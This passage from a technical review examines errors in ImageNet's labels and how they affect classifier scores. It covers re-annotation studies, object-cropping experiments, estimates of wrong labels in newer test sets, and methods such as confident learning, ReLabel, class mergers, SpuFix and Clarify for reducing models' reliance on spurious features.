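GPT-5.4 benefits more than EVA-02 from every set of corrected labels, which supports the general pattern. But EVA-02 gains almost 6 points with one set and loses 6 with another. The claim that supervised models gain almost nothing holds for ReImageNet and for Beyer and colleagues' labels, but not for every reasonable correction. A panel that starts from the predictions of supervised models may be more inclined to accept those predictions.

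The annotators of ReImageNet could have the opposite bias, because they saw OpenCLIP's suggestions and, in the second round, those of MLLMs. The March study gave annotators all the disputed images again, with four suggestions whose sources were hidden: the old label, the new label, and the answers of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2. GPT-4o's accuracy on the disputed images with one class rose from 34% to 55% when measured against the revised labels. The annotators may have corrected real mistakes, or plausible suggestions may have swayed them.

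The same exercise raises doubts about the first round of labels. The annotators reconsidered the disputed one-class images on which GPT-4o had given a valid answer that contradicted the new label, and rejected the new label completely in 50.6% of cases. These rejections cover about a quarter of all disputed one-class images, so the March study's accuracies on disputed images can only be approximate.

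#### An expert's labels for the weasel family

The March study also tested its models on 159 images from the four weasel-family classes that an expert had relabelled for Kisel and colleagues. The expert had changed the labels of 47 images. The VLMs and the class-name version of DINOv3 got 74% to 89% of these right, and the models that use ImageNet's labels got 55% to 62%. The MLLMs ranged from 13% to 74%, so the expert's labels support the difference between VLMs and supervised models more strongly than the difference between MLLMs and supervised models.

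These images also hint at how a supervised model handles inconsistent labels. They include 65 domestic ferrets, of which 40 have the old label "black-footed ferret" and the rest mostly "polecat". After the "black-footed ferret" class was renamed "domestic ferret", GPT-4o put all 65 in it, while the supervised model EVA-02 put only 39 there. EVA-02 also chose this class for 37 of the 50 images with the old label "black-footed ferret", and ten of those 50 are not among the 65. So it must have chosen the class for at least 27 of the 40 ferrets with that old label and at most 12 of the other 25.

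EVA-02 thus seems to sort domestic ferrets partly by the label that ImageNet gave them, at rates of at least 68% and at most 48%. Something in the pictures must vary with the label, perhaps the setting or the colour of the fur. With so few images, a difference of 20 points could be chance, though the true difference is probably larger than this minimum. Replacing the backgrounds of the 65 photographs would show whether the setting matters.

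#### Toys and drawings

ReImageNet allows a modest test of generalisation on correctly labelled images, because its special cases include 410 one-class images in which the object is a toy, a drawing or another imitation. MLLMs were 1 to 2 points less accurate on these than on one-class images in general, VLMs about 4 points, and the models that use ImageNet's labels 4 to 10 points. Errors in the old labels can't explain this difference, because the labels are new. The models that use ImageNet's labels may depend more on details of typical photographs, but MLLMs and VLMs were probably also trained on many more drawings.

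On 284 images where one has to read text to identify the object, MLLMs and VLMs did 6 to 16 points better than usual, while EfficientNetV2 did 7 points worse. Reading text helps on these images, but a printed word usually isn't part of what defines an object, so a model that relies on it may be misled by a wrong word.

### Cropping the objects

The new boxes let researchers show a model each object separately. Volkov and colleagues made tight crops of all 96,051 boxes, which cover 33% of the original image on average. They also made 38,628 expanded crops by enlarging a box in all directions until it reached another box or the edge of the image. These cover 82% of the image on average and contain only one annotated object.

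| | Complete image | Tight crops | Expanded crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 59.7% | 65.8% |
| SigLIP 2 giant | 89.0% | 71.4% | 78.9% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.3% | 63.7% | 76.7% |
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 58.0% | 77.8% |

EVA-02 loses 33.5 points on the tight crops, while Gemma 4, the only MLLM in this test, loses 15.7. In their conclusion, Volkov and colleagues attribute this to removing the scene's context. This would be strong evidence that supervised models depend on an object's surroundings if the missing context were the only cause.

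But tight cropping changes more than the context. A small, distant object becomes a blurry picture that fills the frame, unlike most images a supervised model has trained on. Volkov and colleagues mention this as a likely reason for the drop. Scoring also becomes stricter, because "computer mouse" is the only accepted answer for a crop of the mouse, even if the full photograph of the desk had several. And since every box counts separately, cluttered photographs with many small objects have more weight than before.

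EVA-02 still loses 13.6 points on the expanded crops, although they keep most of the background. If an image has only one box, the expanded crop is the complete image. Missing context is therefore unlikely to explain most of this loss, and the stricter scoring and the choice of objects probably contribute a good deal.

The models also differ much less on the expanded crops, where EVA-02 loses 15% of its original accuracy, Gemma 4 loses 13% and SigLIP 2 giant loses 11%. On the tight crops, they lose 37%, 21% and 20%. So supervised models have particular trouble with tight crops, but this could be due to the size and framing of the object as much as to the lack of surroundings. The experiment by Fatima and colleagues is better evidence that the surroundings matter, because it changed the background while keeping the object the same size.

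### Label errors in newer test sets

Researchers often measure generalisation by testing ImageNet models on other image collections with the same classes. If some labels in these collections are wrong, a model can seem to generalise badly even when it has recognised the object.

Recht and colleagues made ImageNetV2 by repeating ImageNet's procedure. When Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 100 of their model's apparent errors on it, they found that 47 were correct answers or involved problematic labels.

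This doesn't explain why models do worse on ImageNetV2, however, since the proportion of false errors was about the same on ImageNet (44%). If a model had an error rate of 4% on ImageNet and 8% on ImageNetV2, removing the false errors would reduce the rates to about 2.2% and 4.2%. The gap would shrink from 4 points to 2, but the error rate on ImageNetV2 would still be nearly twice as high.

Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of label errors in six such test sets without relabelling them. Their method has three steps:

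1. Find the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 giant give the same answer.
2. Count how often this shared answer contradicts the test set's label, and how often it contradicts the new labels on ImageNet images of the same classes.
3. Subtract the ImageNet rate from the test set's rate, and attribute the excess to wrong labels.

| Test set | Images | Same answer | Contradicts label | Rate on ImageNet | Estimated wrong labels |
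|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 6,801 | 11.15% | 4.74% | 436 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 3,541 | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 22,622 | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 33,120 | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2,861 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 11,916 | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 |
| CounterAnimal | 13,334 | 10,444 | 4.76% | 1.95% | 293 |

The 11.15% for ImageNetV2 and 14.80% for ImageNet-A apply only to images on which the two models agree. The estimated wrong labels make up 4.4% of all images in ImageNetV2 and 5.8% in ImageNet-A.

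Volkov and colleagues say these estimates are lower bounds if the models behave consistently across datasets. Their conclusion that the newer test sets "inherit and amplify" ImageNet's errors doesn't follow, because the ImageNet rates come from the corrected labels, which accept any valid class in an image. The other test sets still have their creators' labels, usually one per image. A fair comparison would have used ImageNet's old labels, about 12% of which are wrong.

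#### When two models share a mistake

The lower bound depends on whether the two models share wrong answers equally often on both sets of images. Volkov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 giant because they regard the models' errors as uncorrelated, citing the March study. But that study tested GPT-4o, an earlier model, and describes the errors of MLLMs and other models as weakly correlated.

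The new results suggest that the errors of GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 giant are correlated. On ImageNet, GPT-5.4 is wrong on 22.4% of the images and SigLIP 2 giant on 11.0%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 2.5% of the images, and they would give the same wrong answer on fewer still. When the two models agree, their answer contradicts the new labels on 4.74% of the images. If they agree on ImageNet at least as often as on ImageNetV2 (68% of the time), that is at least 3.2% of all images. Some of these may be remaining errors in the new labels, but the rest suggest that the same images are difficult for both models.

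The assumption is weakest for ImageNet-A. As Peychev and colleagues describe, its creators selected photographs that a set of ResNet-50 networks had misclassified with high confidence. Such images often resemble another class, so two models are more likely to choose the same wrong class.

The figures for ImageNet-A could arise without any wrong labels. Suppose that every label is correct, that each model recognises 63% of the images and that their errors are independent. Both models would be right on about 40% of the images and both wrong on about 14%. If they chose the same wrong answer half of the time when both were wrong, they would share a wrong answer on 7% of the images. The actual figures are almost identical: the models share an answer that matches the label on 40% of the images and one that contradicts it on 7%. The estimate of 433 could therefore be much too high, although ImageNet-A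 may still have label errors, and agreeing on half of the joint mistakes would be a lot.

It could also be too low, because the method misses a wrong label if the two models disagree or if both repeat it. The figures are therefore best treated as rough indications rather than lower bounds. The ImageNetV2 figure is the most credible, because its images are the most similar to ImageNet's and Vasudevan and colleagues found many wrong labels there by hand.

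The uncertainty matters most for test sets meant to measure reliance on spurious features, such as CounterAnimal, which compares a model's accuracy on animals in common and uncommon surroundings. If the wrong labels are concentrated in the uncommon group, a model that recognises every animal will still appear to depend on the background. The estimate of 293 wrong labels covers the whole of CounterAnimal, and Volkov and colleagues don't report how many are in each group.

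## Repairing the labels, the class list and the training

Correcting the validation labels changes a classifier's score without changing how it classifies images. ReImageNet covers only the validation set, and Volkov and colleagues make no claims about the training set. To change what a model relies on, researchers have to repair the training labels, repair the class list or alter the model. They have tried all three, and accuracy usually rises a little. It is much less clear whether models rely less on spurious features afterward, because several of the studies measured only accuracy.

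### Finding wrong labels automatically

Relabelling 1.28 million training images by hand would be very expensive. Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, point out that five experts on an earlier project needed more than three months to label 2,000 images. Researchers have therefore used classifiers to look for errors. A common method, called confident learning, works like this:

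1. A classifier computes its confidence in every class for images it has not trained on.
2. For each class, the method averages the classifier's confidence in that class over all the images with that label.
3. If the classifier's confidence in some other class is above that class's average, the method flags the image and proposes the other class as its label.

Suppose a classifier's average confidence in "tiger" is 90% for images labelled "tiger". If its confidence in "tiger" is 95% for an image labelled "tiger cat", that image is probably a mislabelled tiger.

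Kertész (2021), in *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset*, used eight small networks to clean up the training set. He divided the images into four parts and had each network classify each part after training on the other three. He changed a label only if all eight networks flagged it and produced no more than two alternatives between them. He removed an image if the networks produced four or more different labels. He also removed it if no network had the existing label among its top five predictions, unless heatmaps suggested that a network had located the object. This process changed 110,839 labels, nearly 9% of the training set, and removed 48,581 images, just under 4%.

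Kertész then merged some overlapping classes and trained three networks on the result. The table shows their top-1 accuracy on a validation set that he had cleaned in a similar way:

| Network | Original training set | Cleaned training set |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 77.9% | 78.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 80.7% | 83.1% |

The two networks that gained more than 2 points are of types that were used to choose the new labels for both the training and validation sets. ShuffleNetV2, which was used for neither, gained only 0.4 points. With three networks this could be a coincidence, but some of the gain may come from matching the panel's predictions rather than from better labels. Kertész doesn't compare the two training sets on validation images he left unchanged, which would have helped to settle this.

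He also found that removing too many training images lowers accuracy, by 1.5 to 2.5 points in early trials that removed 8% to 15% of them. He suggests that images with wrong labels still help a network learn useful features.

#### When cleaning strengthens a spurious feature

Confident learning assumes that there is good evidence for another label when the classifier prefers it. For equivalent classes there is none, and the method can make the dataset worse. In the earlier invented example, 70 of 100 "notebook" images and 40 of 100 "laptop" images have a white background. A classifier that has learned these frequencies is 64% confident in "notebook" on white backgrounds and 67% confident in "laptop" on other backgrounds. Its average confidence in "notebook" over the images labeled "notebook" is 55%, and the corresponding average for "laptop" is also 55%.

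Both 64% and 67% are above the average, so the method flags all 40 laptops on white backgrounds as notebooks and all 30 notebooks on other backgrounds as laptops. If someone accepts these corrections, every image with a white background will be labeled "notebook" and every other image "laptop". The background will then predict the label 100% of the time instead of 65%, so training on the corrected labels would reward a network more for using it.

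Requiring several networks to agree doesn't prevent this if they have all learned the same background from the same images. Kertész merged laptops and notebooks after the cleaning, so any such changes between the two no longer matter. The problem can still affect equivalent pairs that nobody has merged.

#### Two calibrated models

In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler rule with much stronger classifiers. They first calibrate two of the most accurate ImageNet models on half of the validation set, rescaling their outputs so that, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In the other half, they flag every image for which both models' top answers contradict the label. Keeping only high-confidence answers gives fewer but more reliable flags.

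The new rule flagged 2,277 of the 25,000 images, including 1,283 that confident learning also flagged. Trained annotators reviewed 1,000 flagged images and judged that about 66.5% of the 994 images flagged only by the new rule were real errors, compared with 53.7% of the 82 flagged only by confident learning. Deleting those 994 images without checking them would therefore be a mistake in about a third of cases.

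Hao and colleagues also define errors broadly. Their categories include images with several objects, where the label is incomplete rather than wrong, and classes at different levels of detail. The share of labels that are simply wrong may therefore be lower than 66.5%.

A more serious limitation is that ImageNet classifiers have learned many of ImageNet's mistakes. In the study of 625 classes, EVA-02 repeated the old label on 61% of the disputed images, and a rule based on disagreement can't flag an error that the model repeats. The rule should work well for an isolated mistake, such as a warplane labeled "projectile", but badly for a class like "black-footed ferret", where most of the labels are wrong.

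After cleaning, a combination of two other leading models scored 96.3%, up from 90.1%. Hao and colleagues infer that ImageNet is nearly saturated. But part of the rise comes from the cleaning method itself, because the images on which two strong classifiers contradict the label will include some that are difficult rather than mislabeled, and similar classifiers tend to get these wrong too. The researchers did not train any model on the cleaned labels, so their results don't show what a model would learn from them.

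### Several labels, tied to regions

A correct label can become wrong during training. Networks usually train on random crops of each photograph. In the standard setup, a crop covers 8% to 100% of the image and keeps the label of the whole photograph. Yun and colleagues show a picture labelled "ox" that also contains a barn and a fence. A crop containing only the barn would train the network to label a barn as an ox.

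Yun and colleagues drew 100 random crops from each validation image and compared them with the bounding boxes. About 8% of the crops didn't touch the box. At that rate, a network that trains for 300 passes over the data gets about 24 crops of each photograph without the labelled object. Only 23.5% of crops overlapped the box by more than half, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. This figure overstates the problem, because a close-up that shows only part of an ox also has a low overlap.

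Their remedy, called ReLabel, gives each region of a training image its own labels:

1. A strong classifier, EfficientNet-L2, processes the complete image. It normally averages its features over the image before it names a class. The researchers remove this averaging, so the classifier produces a separate set of class scores for each cell of a 15 by 15 grid.
2. They store the grid, keeping only the five highest-scoring classes to save space.
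3. When the training program draws a random crop, it looks up the part of the grid that the crop covers, averages the scores there and converts them into probabilities.
4. The new network trains to match these probabilities instead of a single label.

A crop of the barn can now have "barn" as its main label, and a crop that shows both the animal and the barn can have a label split between them. When a crop misses the box completely, the highest probability in its label averages below 60%, so the network no longer learns to give a confident answer for it.

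The table shows what each part of the method contributed to the accuracy of a ResNet-50:

| Training labels | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% |
| Machine, one per image | 77.5% |
| Machine, one per region | 78.4% |
| Machine, several per image | 78.5% |
| Machine, several per region | 78.9% |

Replacing each label with the classifier's top prediction made no difference. This may be because EfficientNet-L2 was fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels and repeats many of their errors. The improvement came from allowing several labels and tying them to regions. The complete method also raised accuracy on the ReaL labels from 83.6% to 85.0%, so the network wasn't just getting better at matching ImageNet's single labels. An earlier method by Beyer and colleagues removes training images whose labels don't match a strong classifier's predictions. In the same comparison, it left ReaL accuracy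 at 83.6%.

#### The effect on background reliance

Yun and colleagues also tested for reliance on spurious features with the background challenge, which places objects on backgrounds chosen to mislead the classifier. ResNet-50 got 25.9% right after training on the original labels and 34.6% after training on the new ones. This 8.7-point gain is far larger than the 1.4-point gain on ordinary images, and Yun and colleagues attribute it to the regional labels.

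That explanation is plausible, because crops without the object can easily teach a network the background. But the new labels did more than correct faults in the old ones. They came from a much stronger classifier that had also trained on 300 million other images, and a network can learn a lot by imitating such a teacher. The teacher's quality matters, since labels from a weaker classifier, EfficientNet-B1, lowered accuracy to 76.1%. The researchers ran the background challenge only on the complete method. Testing the other variants in the table would have shown whether the regions, the additional labels or the teacher accounted for the result.

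An experiment on COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects, separates the effect of regional labels from that of the teacher. COCO's images already have several labels each, so the researchers only had to use the outlines to work out which objects each crop contained. Training on these labels raised a ResNet-50's score from 69.0 to 73.2 without a teacher, slightly above the 72.7 it reached with machine-made regional labels. Correct regional labels can therefore improve a classifier on their own, although this experiment measured only how well it recognised objects.

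Machine-generated regional labels can also pass on the teacher's spurious features. Each grid cell draws on information from a wide area around it. If the teacher recognises a puck by the ice and the players, it may label an empty stretch of ice "puck", and the new network will learn the same association.

### Merging, redefining or accepting either answer

Better labelling can't fix a pair like "laptop" and "notebook", because both labels are correct. Researchers can instead accept either answer when scoring the model, rewrite the definitions, or merge the classes.

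#### Accepting either answer

Volkov and colleagues accept either answer for equivalent classes. This gives a fairer score, but it comes after training and can't affect what the model has learned. Consider again a classifier that recognises every portable computer and uses the background to choose between the two names. The table compares it with one that chooses at random, on photographs like those in training and on photographs where the backgrounds are swapped:

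| | Original label | Either label |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the background, familiar photographs | 65% | 100% |
| Uses the background, swapped photographs | 35% | 100% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 100% |

All three sets of answers get the same lenient score, which is correct because they are equally good. But the lenient score also hides the only sign that the first classifier uses the background.

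#### Rewriting the definitions

A new definition can separate two classes if they really differ, or rename a class to match its pictures. This can immediately change a vision-language model's answers, as renaming "canoe" to "kayak" did. A new definition affects a supervised classifier only if someone relabels the training images to match and retrains the classifier.

ReImageNet's definitions aren't ready for this use. Volkov and colleagues based them on the validation images and warn that they may not fit the training set, where most images labeled "canoe" do show canoes. They also note that a mistake in a definition affects every image of the class.

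Merging or redefining classes can't remove every overlap. A wool cardigan belongs to both "cardigan", which names the garment, and "wool", which names the material. Both classes make sense, so a picture of one needs both labels to be described properly.

#### Merging the classes

Merging does change what training rewards. For an image labelled "notebook", the loss splits into two parts:

−log *p*(notebook) = −log *p*(portable computer) − log *p*(notebook, given a portable computer),

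where *p*(portable computer) is the sum of the probabilities for "laptop" and "notebook". The second part is the cost of choosing between the names. In the invented example, it averages 0.693 without the background and 0.647 with it. After a merger there is no choice to make, so the second part disappears and the background earns nothing there.

After two duplicate classes are merged, a network no longer lowers its loss by telling them apart, but it can still do so by using any feature that correlates with the object. For example, if white backgrounds are more common behind portable computers than behind desktop computers, the network can still use the background to distinguish the two.

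Kertész moved all the images of some classes into a neighbouring class and left a single black picture in each empty one, so that the networks kept their 1,000 outputs. His mergers include:

| Merged class | New class |
|---|---|
| Typewriter keyboard, space bar | Computer keyboard |
| Notebook | Laptop |
| Sunglass | Sunglasses |
| African elephant, Indian elephant | Tusker |
| Tiger cat | Tabby |
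| Academic gown | Mortarboard |

The first merger resolves the conflict over "space bar", because a photograph of a keyboard now has the same label whichever part the searcher had in mind. But it also removes the real distinction between computers and typewriters, and merging the elephant classes removes a real distinction too.

The last merger goes too far, because a gown and a mortarboard often appear together but neither is a kind of the other. Some pictures in the merged class may show only a gown and others only the cap, so the graduation ceremony is part of what they have in common. As with "leaf beetle", a class that covers two different things can make a network rely more on the setting.

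Kertész expected the mergers to have little effect on accuracy, because they concern about 0.04% of the images. He probably meant 4%, since he counts 42 classes out of 1,000. About half of these classes lose their images, which make up some 2% of the validation set. He seems to have merged the classes in the validation set too, so a network trained on the original classes gets no credit for answering "notebook" to a picture of a notebook. Some of the gains in his first experiment may come from this alone. He didn't test the mergers separately from the other changes, and he measured only accuracy.

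Comparing a network trained on separate classes with one trained on merged classes, as suggested for "space bar", would directly test the claim about near-identical classes. Comparing networks trained on original and human-corrected labels would do the same for wrong labels. Kertész retrained on merged classes but did not measure reliance on the background, while Yun and colleagues measured it but did not isolate the effect of correcting the labels. The usual test sets would need additions, since Neuhaus and colleagues left equivalent pairs out of Spurious ImageNet.

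### Altering the model instead of the labels

Two methods try to weaken a spurious feature's influence on the answers of a classifier that has already learned it. Neither method involves correcting labels.

#### SpuFix

Neuhaus and colleagues had broken each class score into a constant plus contributions from separate directions in the network's features, and had found 322 directions that respond to something spurious. Their repair, SpuFix, sets the contribution of such a direction to zero whenever it is positive:

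new score = old score − sum of max(*α*ₗ, 0) over the class's spurious directions *l*,

where *α*ₗ is the contribution of direction *l*. As an invented example, suppose a photograph shows a bee on a bird feeder. The "hummingbird" score consists of a constant of 6, a contribution of −3 because there is no bird, and 4 for the feeder, or 7 in total. If the score for "bee" is 5, the classifier answers "hummingbird". With SpuFix the feeder adds nothing, the score drops to 3, and the answer is "bee".

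The method needs no new training and can be transferred to other networks. For each spurious direction, it finds the direction in the other network's features that varies most closely with the original across the class's training images. It then removes the matched direction's positive contributions in the same way.

The table shows how well several classifiers distinguish images with the object from images with only the spurious feature. A perfect score is 1:

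| Model | Before | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, used to find the features | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet-1k only | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5, ImageNet-1k only | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet-21k first | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| EVA-Giant | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The first model's ordinary accuracy fell by 0.6 points, while the other models' accuracy didn't change. Neuhaus and colleagues see the drop as a good sign, because some of the new errors are on images where the crop has removed the puck or the balance beam.

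The large improvement in the first row is partly due to the choice of test images, which the researchers collected by looking for high values along the same directions that SpuFix cuts off. The gains for the other models are better evidence, but they are small.

Judging from its formula, SpuFix may be unable to remove a feature completely partly because it measures each contribution from the class average. If a feature adds *f* to the score and is present in a share *q* of the class's training images, its contribution is (1 − *q*)*f* when it is present and −*qf* when it is absent. SpuFix removes the first contribution but keeps the second, so the difference the feature makes falls from *f* to *qf*.

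The bird feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird images, so this removes 85% of the effect. For a feature present in 90% of a class's images, it would remove only 10%. The calculation assumes that one direction captures the whole feature, which is rarely quite true. But it implies that SpuFix works best on features that appear occasionally, such as feeders, and worst on those that are nearly always present, such as the keys around a space bar.

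#### Retraining with Clarify

Clarify, the software by Lee and colleagues, lets a user describe a model's errors in a short phrase and also uses that phrase to retrain the model. CLIP first splits the class's training images by how well they match the phrase, as it did with the validation images. The training procedure then computes each group's average loss and reduces the higher average.

Only the last layer changes, so the network keeps its features but weights them differently. If it does badly on images of sliding doors with a car, for example, that group has the larger loss, and the weights shift until its loss is closer to the loss on sliding doors without a car.

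Lee and colleagues first tried this on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the spurious features are the background and gender. The table gives the worst-group accuracy, followed by the average accuracy. For Clarify, it uses the best phrase from each of 26 people without special training:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4% / 96.0% | 31.1% / 95.4% |
| Ordinary training, classes balanced | 48.6% / 95.2% | 65.8% / 93.4% |
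| Clarify | 69.8% / 84.1% | 83.7% / 93.2% |

The participants spent under three minutes on each dataset to obtain this improvement. On Waterbirds, however, it came with a 12-point drop in average accuracy, and on CelebA, balancing the classes alone achieved more than half of the improvement.

For ImageNet, the researchers wrote 31 phrases themselves. Retraining raised average accuracy on the harder groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. They had chosen these groups because the original model did badly on them in the validation set, and they measured the improvement on the same set. Some of the original errors were probably due to chance, so almost any retrained model might do slightly better on these groups. Retraining the same layer without the phrases would have shown how much of the improvement came from this effect.

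For overlapping classes, a higher score on the harder group could even mean that the model relies more on a spurious feature. One example is the phrase "computer mouse" for the class "space bar". If the harder images are those with a mouse, many of them probably have other correct labels too, but Clarify pushes the model to predict "space bar" for all of them. The model could easily do this by treating the mouse as evidence for a space bar.
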